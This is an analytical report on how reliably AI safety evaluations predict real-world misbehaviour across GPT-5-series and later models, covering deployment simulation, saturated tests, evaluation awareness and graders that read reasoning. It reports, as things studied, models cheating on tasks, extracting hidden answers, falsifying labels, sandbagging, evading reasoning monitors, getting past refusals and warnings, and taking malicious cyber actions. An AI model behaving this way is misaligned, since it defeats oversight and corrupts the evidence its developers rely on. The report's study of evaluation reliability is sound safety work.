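Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The only forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either of the simpler methods. The final advantage over Challenging Prompts has a p-value just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat it as confirmatory, because the corrections came after the outcomes were known.

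The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions and for correcting mistakes that had favoured their own method. OpenAI's announcement presents the results more favourably. It describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered without mentioning the revision, and it compares the simulation with the simpler methods only for large changes.

### How often a reassuring forecast was wrong

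These figures mostly describe average accuracy, but a decision-maker with a reassuring result needs to know how often such results turn out to be wrong. The forecasts had no pass mark, so the closest equivalent to passing is a forecast that a misbehaviour will become less common.

Williams and colleagues list 27 cases in which both methods can be checked, covering nine types of misbehaviour across three releases. The simulation method forecasts the direction of change by comparing a simulated rate for the old model with one for the new. The counts below are calculated from their list.

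| Forecast before release | Real rate rose | Real rate fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: fall | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Simulation: rise | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Challenging Prompts: fall | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Challenging Prompts: rise | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Challenging Prompts: no change | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The real rate rose in five of the 16 cases (31%) where the simulation predicted a fall, and in three of the ten (30%) where Challenging Prompts did. By these counts, the new method's predictions of a fall were no more reliable than the old method's.

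The simulation's forecasts of a rise were more reliable than those from Challenging Prompts. When the simulation forecast a rise, the rate rose in nine of 11 cases, compared with nine of 14 for Challenging Prompts. A forecast rise multiplied the odds of an actual rise (the likelihood ratio) by about 4.2 with the simulation and 1.7 with Challenging Prompts. A forecast fall multiplied those odds by about 0.4 with either method.

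Some of the five rises that followed a reassuring forecast from the simulation were small. Violent content rose from 11.3 to 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies, and harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Only one rate rose to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. This was sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, where the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. At a hypothetical 10 million replies a day, that rise would mean about 3,600 more cases a day.

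The sample is also small. With five wrong forecasts in 16, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrong forecasts runs from about 11% to 59%. With three wrong in ten, it runs from about 7% to 65%. These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but the same three releases and nine misbehaviours appear throughout, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The data can't show which method's reassurance is more reliable, but they make it hard to believe that either is almost always right.

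In these data, agreement between the two methods that the rate would fall was no more reliable than Challenging Prompts by itself. Challenging Prompts pointed to a fall in ten cases, and the simulation did too in all ten, but the rate rose in three of them. The simulation also missed two other rises.

Someone reading a briefing would probably compare the forecast for a new model with the previous model's real rate. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour forecast for GPT-5.4, this comparison was less reliable when it suggested an improvement than when it suggested a rise. Calculations from the published rates show that 11 forecasts were below GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate rose in five of those cases. One of the five was encouraging users to depend emotionally on the model, which was forecast at 10.6 per 100,000 but rose from 12.6 to 32.1. The other nine forecasts were above GPT-5.2's rate,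 and the rate rose in eight of those cases. One reason for this imbalance is that 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, which made GPT-5.4 look better than it turned out to be.

### Extremism

Challenging Prompts was falsely reassuring about extremist content (praise, propaganda, recruitment and help for extremist causes). All four models scored 0.0% unsafe, but the real rate rose 18-fold with GPT-5.1 (to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies), fell with GPT-5.2 and rose 5.6-fold with GPT-5.4 (to 4.6).

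The rates were so low that extremist content remained rarer than most other misbehaviours even after an 18-fold rise. But the score was perfect all four times, so a board that looked only at the score would not have seen the rise.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change all three times, though it forecast the same rate, 1.3 per 100,000, for each new model. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count, so in a sample of about 200,000 replies, 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to about two observed cases and 0.8 to about one. The forecast that extremism would rise with GPT-5.4 therefore seems to rest on finding two cases instead of one. It was correct, but with so few cases, chance could easily have reversed it.

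### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, about 85% lower, but the real rate rose to 35.2. At 10 million replies a day, OpenAI would have expected 170 cases daily and seen 3,520.

Chance variation in sampling can't explain an error this large. At the real rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, but the forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three. Calculator hacking was also a known problem by then, and the audit could detect it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. Detecting a misbehaviour in one model's simulation therefore did not guarantee that the next simulation would measure it well.

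To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using real conversations with that model. The users' messages were now of the same kind as in real use, so any remaining difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as software settings or tools that behaved differently. They then compared this simulation with the original forecast to measure how much the change in users' messages mattered.

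The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they have since corrected this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but the published forecasts don't test that.

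Users' messages may also have changed little because the GPT-5 models were similar to one another. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy for a model with very different abilities, since people may use it in new ways.

### Simulating agents that use tools

Simulated environments matter more for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in a single task. A developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to generate each tool's response.

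The test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. The model that simulated the tools' replies could look up what the tools had returned in the original task, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, search past tool calls, and read some network services without changing them. An AI judge then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this access, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the model had all of it.

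That is good evidence that the simulation seems realistic to this judge, but Williams and colleagues had refined it over eight rounds against judges of the same kind, so a more perceptive model might still notice the difference. They also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. Calculator hacking had failed this kind of check in ordinary chat. They used the same method to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 looked worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study doesn't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real behaviour.

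Conventional tests of coding agents can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared six models' results on a safety test about respecting warnings with the models' behaviour in similar real situations in Codex. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

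One explanation is that the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen studied six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly. Their results still show that it would be a mistake to correct every test score downwards for evaluation awareness, because the scores in this study needed correcting upwards.

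### Forecasts without private data

Deployment simulation needs recent user conversations, which companies usually can't share with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and agreed to have their anonymised chats released.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for an outsider with no better data, but a weak basis for choosing between two models.

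Two members of the team, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), added GPT-5 and an older model, o3, in a separate analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that WildChat forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and that 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

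For the six misbehaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the other types. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight misbehaviours that includes these six, so a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging may explain much of the 37-fold difference. Larger errors for these six are still plausible, because WildChat has few agentic conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

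This limits what an outside evaluator could learn about a current model. The six agent-like misbehaviours include GPT-5.4's four most common, so WildChat is least accurate for the problems users meet most often.

Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for presenting uncertain information as certain roughly tripled. An evaluator without the reasoning can still count many kinds of failure, but may badly miscount those that depend on what the model knew.

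Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model to check the replies for any kind of misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for serious misalignment. The two methods ranked these 11 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

No one has checked either ranking against how other companies' models behave with real users, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and might share the bias.

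### A record from one company

OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the forecasts and graded the outcomes. No one seems to have independently replicated the work, and Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public data predict their own models' behaviour. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026, but they will first look at models during training and internal use, according to the announcement thezvi quotes. For now, no outsider checks the forecasts of behaviour after release.

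The same graders produce both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so the two can match closely even if the graders miss some cases both times. A grader may also raise more false alarms about one model than another. In *GPT 5.5*, an analysis of that model's system card, thezvi notes that tests on realistic user traffic showed more overconfident answers and more claims to be human. OpenAI suspected that false alarms might explain the apparent changes and planned to investigate. thezvi argues that a company without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst. That is sensible when a mistake would do serious harm, but a grading error could then delay a release.

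OpenAI could check its forecasts only for models that it released, so it could not have checked a forecast of behaviour bad enough to stop a release. Its results therefore come from models it already considered acceptable, and they may not show how well the method would work on a much worse one.

The study also covered only behaviours common enough to measure. OpenAI says that the method can't measure those that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. All 20 types were failures in chat, some serious, such as sexual content about minors or help with violent crime. None was a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the median error of a factor of 1.5 can't be used to estimate the error in predicting such events.

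## Whether an evaluation stays accurate from one model generation to the next

OpenAI could measure the accuracy of its GPT-5.4 forecasts only after it had released GPT-5.4, and by then the next decision concerned a different model. Companies always have to borrow accuracy figures from past models in this way. A borrowed figure is right only if four things have stayed the same:

- **Sensitivity:** the evaluation flags the same share of bad models as before.
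- **Specificity:** it passes the same share of good ones.
- **Base rate:** the same share of comparable releases would go badly.
- **Relation between score and outcome:** a given score still goes with the same rate of misbehaviour in real use.

When evaluators forecast outcomes from a score, they rely on the relation between the two, which can change even if the score doesn't. GPT-5.1 failed 6.6% of the Challenging Prompts for sexual content and GPT-5.4 failed 6.7%. But in the real conversations that Williams and colleagues studied, GPT-5.1 produced such content in 53 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 110.

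### A steady pass rate and a sixfold rise in risk

Suppose a company uses the evaluation from the invented 1,000-release example on the next generation of models. The new models can do more, so 30% of releases would now go badly instead of 10%. They also recognise the evaluation more often, so it catches only 40% of bad models instead of 70%. Specificity is still 90%.

| Per 1,000 releases (invented) | Earlier generation | Next generation |
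|---|---|---|
| Would go badly | 100 | 300 |
| Bad models that pass | 30 | 180 |
| Good models that pass | 810 | 630 |
| All models that pass | 840 | 810 |
| Residual risk after a pass | 3.6% | 22% |

The pass rate falls only from 84% to 81% because the two changes affect it in opposite directions. The higher base rate alone would lower it to 72%, and the lower sensitivity alone would raise it to 87%. Both changes increase the residual risk, however, and together they multiply it by six.

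The starting odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from one third to two thirds. Multiplying 3:7 by two thirds gives 2:7, or 22%. A board that knew about the higher base rate but kept the old likelihood ratio would get 12.5%, still little more than half the true figure.

A company that watches its pass rate would not notice any of this. It would need about 2,500 releases from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 81% at the usual 5% significance level. It would detect the change much sooner by tracking outcomes, but only after harm had occurred. At a residual risk of 22%, a company that releases 12 passed models has a 95% chance of at least one bad outcome.

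### Three releases of one series

The best public data on whether evaluations stay accurate across model generations come from the GPT-5 series. For nine types of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues list whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the real rate. They report the totals across three releases, and the breakdown by release was calculated from their list.

| Release | Deployment simulation, correct directions | Challenging Prompts, correct directions |
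|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The accuracy of deployment simulation appears steady and that of Challenging Prompts appears to be improving, but nine cases per release are too few to establish either. With seven correct out of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from 40% to 97%. A method that had become no better than a coin toss would still get at least six of nine right a quarter of the time.

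There are also only three steps between models. Even if the simulation stayed accurate at all three, the chance of a breakdown at each step could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, because a 37% chance of success per step would still produce three successes about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes that the next step will resemble the last three. All four models came from one company within eight months, and the same graders judged them.

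The lines that turned Challenging Prompts scores into forecast rates show how a relation learned from a few models can fail on the next. Each line, fitted to three earlier models, had the form

ln(real rate) = *α* × ln(test failure rate) + *β*

Using it for GPT-5.4 assumes that the relation is a straight line on these axes, that *α* and *β* are the same for the new model, and that the old and new scores measure the same thing. To meet the last condition, OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores because its graders had changed since GPT-5 launched.

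Among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the test prompts for sexual content produced less of it in real use, so the fitted line predicted lower rates for models with worse scores. GPT-5.4 had the worst score of the four models, and the line forecast 54 cases per 100,000 replies, about half the real rate. The published figures imply that the line for violent wrongdoing also predicted lower rates for worse scores. For extremism, every test score was zero, and the line forecast 0.1 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 4.6.

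Deployment simulation needs no such line, but it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues therefore don't claim that it would stay accurate after "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do or has access to.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, which would have been the fourth release in the record, because it had changed its simulation software too much since making the forecasts. OpenAI did check part of the new version by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that the simulated surroundings had become more realistic, but it doesn't show how well the method forecasts a model from its predecessor's conversations. OpenAI says it will prioritize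 such checks in future system cards.

### A back-test of early-warning tests

Some evaluations are meant to give a warning before a dangerous ability appears. They test for simpler abilities that the dangerous one requires, and the company acts when a model's score reaches a set threshold. Such a test stays accurate across generations only if models reach the threshold before they gain the dangerous ability.

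Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked this for two sets of Apollo's own tests. Apollo wrote the first set in May 2024 as early-warning tests for scheming, and used them in its assessment of GPT-4o. Some test whether a model can reason about its own situation. In one task, the model must write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter keeps removing the word, and switch the filter off. Other tests in the set check whether the model can keep track of what somebody else knows. Apollo published the second set in December 2024 to test for scheming itself. In these tests, a model discovers that its goal conflicts with what its developers or users want.

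Apollo later ran 22 models on both sets of tests, 100 times per test. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at the harder levels. At each level, Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds to see whether low scores on the early-warning tests could rule out high scores on the scheming tests. A useful rule might be that no model scoring below 0.3 on the early-warning tests scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests. Some pairs missed few models, but many of those gave rules that were almost trivially true, for example because they counted only scheming scores above 0.85. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

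The easy versions were somewhat useful for prediction, while the hard ones were either no help or misleading. Models should do better on an early-warning test than on the test it is supposed to precede, but with the hard versions they often did not. Apollo attributes this to the hard versions depending on one unexpected insight, such as that something was altering the model's own output. Very capable models often never checked, and scored zero.

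As models improve, they all pass the easy versions of a test, so evaluators who want to reuse it on a new generation have to rely on the hard versions, which predicted worst.

Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper. It covers a small set of tests, and the scheming tests mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. The early-warning scores correlated strongly with the models' general capability (0.82), whereas the correlation for scheming was weaker (0.41) and not statistically significant. The prediction target was also another test, so the study can't show how well either set of tests predicts behaviour after release. The reported errors probably make the early-warning tests look more accurate than they are, because the researchers could look for the best thresholds already knowing the results they were trying to predict.

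### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI used to test whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in data from connected services, an attack known as prompt injection. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1%, GPT-5.4 99.8%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100%. The company then retired the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario in an outside company's benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time. The two tests use different attacks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on the old test did not mean that it was hard to attack.

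Saturation can also make a measurement depend on details that used to be unimportant. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating.

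| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure.

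The choice of how to score cheating had mattered little for an earlier model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor is at least 24. METR had also projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026 if trends held. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came two months later, is within that limit under the standard scoring rule but far above it under the other two, so whether the projection was accurate depends on the scoring rule.

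METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it partly assumes that the new model follows the trend, which the test was supposed to check.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, and that the rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train each model. Evaluators therefore can't subtract a standard amount for cheating, because a correction measured on one model could be badly wrong for its successor. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a score, but it warns that pressure to keep up with fast releases may leave evaluators too little time to do this.

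Replacing a saturated test also disrupts comparisons between model generations. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of existing models. Although the models had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. A company that compared a new model's score on the new tasks with an old model's score on the old tasks would have mistaken part of this shift for progress.

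### Models that recognise more tests

Evaluation awareness lowers a test's sensitivity if bad models behave well when they notice the test. In the invented example, this alone could explain the fall from 70% to 40% if 43% of bad models began to recognise the test and behave well in it, and the test still caught 70% of the rest.

Newer models mention tests more often. OpenAI simulated Astra on about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate was 0.76% when several models originally did the work for staff. Williams and colleagues had found no such gap between simulated and real use for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, so their finding that deployment simulation was realistic for one model and product did not hold for another.

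OpenAI gives two reasons to worry less. First, an AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Second, when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two models therefore doesn't depend on runs in which a model said it suspected an evaluation, though it could still depend on runs in which a model suspected one without saying so.

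Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for the same system card. In a task that involved labelling data for research into the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples, and in 51% when OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort was at its maximum. GPT-5.5's did so in 28%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

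### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Graders that rely on a model's written reasoning can become less accurate from one model to the next even if the graders themselves don't change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

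These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when asked. The company's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that it needs auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

The change matters for the comparison on coding tasks, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there from the models' reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The improvement would disappear if the share of serious misbehaviour the grader caught in Astra was less than 47% of the share it caught in GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data or switching off a monitoring system, which leave traces outside the reasoning. It seems more plausible for subtler behaviour, such as doing safety research badly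 on purpose, which can look like an honest mistake. In AISI's work on cheating, the models' reasoning often contained no mention of the cheating, which adds to the concern.

METR anticipated the problem in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible faults partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught them, which suggested that OpenAI would catch worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. Astra, released in September, showed fewer faults, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. Either better alignment or better concealment would produce that pattern, so evaluators can't determine which occurred by counting flagged faults.

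### Training against the test

Developers use test results to improve their models, which gradually makes the tests less informative. In the first 1,000-release example, the evaluation flags 70 of 100 bad models. Suppose the company retrains those 70 instead of holding them back, and 35 become safe while the other 35 stay bad but learn to pass this evaluation. The number of bad models falls from 100 to 65, but all 65 now pass. If everything else is the same, 910 models pass and 7.1% of them are bad, twice the earlier 3.6%.

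A developer can limit this effect by testing on material that it did not use in training. OpenAI built some of Astra's alignment tests only after training had finished. One measures how often a model tries to get around a second AI model's refusal to permit an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Another measures how often a model tries to get past a warning such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

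Astra can't have memorised tests that did not exist, so these results are better evidence of a real improvement than a higher score on an old test would be. OpenAI added a description of their limits to the card six days after publishing it. The tests cover specific ways of breaking restrictions, and finding no failures in them does not establish that Astra will stay within restrictions elsewhere. The tests are also hard to reuse, because once the company has seen which cases a model fails, it will want to fix them, and the test will no longer be new to the next model.

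OpenAI suggests treating a test like a leaked exam if the model's reasoning refers to how evaluators will grade or monitor it. In both cases, a good result may reflect knowledge of the test more than the behaviour evaluators want to measure.

### New uses

A more capable model attracts new users and new tasks, which can change both the base rate and the relation between score and outcome. Williams and colleagues list new applications, connected tools, world events, privacy changes and seasonal habits among the changes that could make past conversations a poor guide. Typical rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, but the most extreme changes came with new models. An evaluation could therefore look stable on most measures but be wrong on the few that matter most.

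Small differences in how a model is used can greatly change its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports in its card that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A forecast based on the more explicit instructions would be about 30 times too low for customers whose instructions don't mention the internet.

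A product can change while its model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. An accuracy figure from single chat replies is weak evidence about such agents.

### The case for continuity

Companies rarely build a model from nothing, and most releases differ only modestly from the last. If an evaluation worked on the previous model, and the new one has a similar design, training and uses, it is reasonable to expect the evaluation to work about as well again. Evaluators who start from zero with each model lose the useful evidence of how well the evaluation worked before.

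METR made a careful version of this argument in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create the risks it was studying, so it asked whether the new model was only a modest improvement. The time horizon had grown only from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR also found no changes critical for these risks in the model's abilities, design or training incentives, and concluded that its earlier judgement still applied. It warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

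The report also contains evidence that similar models share measurement errors. METR found seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised the estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. The faults had made both estimates too low but hardly affected the comparison between them. A company can therefore often trust a comparison of two closely related models more than either score by itself.

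Similarity between two models is weaker evidence that an evaluation is still accurate when evaluators judge similarity by capability alone. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far more capable than its rivals, yet the model's cheating made the time-horizon test unusable. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had similar rates of many kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. When a new model resembles the previous one, it is reasonable to start from the old accuracy figure, but evaluators still need to run the checks that could overturn it.

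### Rules for revalidating an evaluation

A company can start by back-testing each evaluation on past releases. It sets the thresholds and forecasting method using some models, applies them to a release it has left out, and compares the result with what happened after that release. It should repeat this for each release and report the results separately, because an average can hide a recent decline in accuracy. Common misbehaviours can be measured soon after a release. For example, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates from seven to 21 days after launch.

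The company also has to keep old versions of its evaluations working. If OpenAI had been able to run its earlier simulation software alongside the new version, it could have used GPT-5.5 as another check. When evaluators replace a test, they can run both versions on several past models to see how the scores correspond. If they have no real outcomes to compare with, as with catastrophic harms, they can plant known problems in a copy of the new model and count how many the test finds. Relying on detection rates from copies of the old model would assume that the test works equally well on both models, which is what the evaluators are trying to check.

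The uncertainty should then grow as models get further from those used for validation. The published rates for the nine types of forbidden content show how quickly an old figure becomes inaccurate. The next table, calculated from those rates, compares each model with those one, two and three releases later.

| Distance between models | Comparisons | Median change in real rate | Changed by a factor of 2 or more |
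|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 27 | Factor of 1.5 | 8 (30%) |
| Two releases | 18 | Factor of 1.5 | 6 (33%) |
| Three releases | 9 | Factor of 2.2 | 5 (56%) |

The sample is small and the comparisons overlap, so the table supports only a rough rule. One could treat the change at each release as a random step on a logarithmic scale, so that the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of releases. A forecast accurate to within a factor of 3 after one release would then be accurate to within a factor of 4.7 after two and 9 after four. But version numbers are a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A minor update that lets a model act by itself for hours may be a bigger change than a new generation of chatbot.

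No rule for widening the margin of error can account for a change that makes the test invalid. Before it sees the new model's results, the company should therefore list which changes would void the old accuracy figure. Otherwise, a team that likes the results has an incentive to call the change minor.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, graders or simulation software | Comparisons with older scores | Run both versions on the same past models |
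| Scores close to the maximum | The test's ability to tell models apart | Add harder tests and back-test them |
| Clearly more signs of evaluation awareness | Sensitivity | Compare behaviour on the same tasks with and without cues |
| Less readable reasoning or a new architecture | The graders' accuracy | Regrade cases with known answers |
| Training on the test or on close copies of it | Sensitivity | Test on material written after training |
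| New tools, users or freedom to act | Base rate, and the relation between score and outcome | Forecast and check the new use separately |

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to such a list. It stated the assumptions behind its conclusion, including that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and had no particular reason to expect that reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR assumed. OpenAI vouched for these points, and METR did not verify them. But because METR wrote them down, a reader in September 2026 could see that OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning would rule out reusing the argument for Astra without new work.

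Astra's architecture shows why a company needs to list its reasons for retesting graders in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. If a company has already listed a new architecture as a reason to retest its graders, it can do so without first settling who is right.

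Such rules would void almost every accuracy figure, because hardly any major release leaves the tests, the training and the uses all unchanged. Releases can also follow each other quickly, as when OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. A company could still release a model after its figure was voided, but it would stop quoting the old accuracy, use a much wider range for the risk, and rely more on safeguards that work even if the evaluation was wrong. In the invented example, a board that allowed for a base rate of 10% to 30% and a sensitivity of 40% to 70% would have put the risk after a pass at 3.6% to 22%. That range is uncomfortably wide, but it includes the true figure, which was six times the old estimate of 3.6%.

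## How to present evaluation reliability to leadership

Evaluators who put the risk of a bad outcome after a pass at 3.6% to 22% could tell the board that "the model passed" or that "up to 22 in 100 releases like this one would go badly." Both statements describe the same evaluation, but the board could easily approve the release after hearing the first and delay it after hearing the second.

### One result in seven formats

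The next table shows one result from the invented example of 1,000 releases, in which 100 releases would go badly and the evaluation catches 70 of them. The score and the past record are also invented.

| Format | What leaders read | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | "The model passed." | How close the model came to the threshold, and how often bad models pass |
| Score | "The model refused 97% of dangerous requests." | What 97% implies about harm after release |
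| Verbal rating | "The remaining risk is low." | Which probabilities the writer counts as low |
| Probability | "The risk of a bad outcome is 3.6%." | How uncertain the inputs are |
| Range | "The risk is between 3.6% and 22%." | Which end is more likely, and what would have to be true for the higher figure |
| Natural frequencies | "Of 840 models that pass, 30 go badly." | That nobody has observed 840 such models |
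| Forecast with its past record | "The estimated risk is 3.6%. Of 12 earlier models that passed, one went badly." | Whether the new model resembles the earlier ones |

A pass/fail result is enough for someone checking only that the company followed its own rule, but it is the worst format for someone judging the risk.

Small differences between scores often mean little, so a score can be less informative than it looks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated saturation high or very high in 29 of them, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched closely together. With a combined score, a model's ranking can also depend on which tests went into the score, as Gringras found.

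A natural frequency such as "30 of 840" sounds like a count of real releases, but it may come from multiplying three guesses. A briefing that uses natural frequencies should therefore state whether its counts are observed or estimated.

### Experiments on natural frequencies

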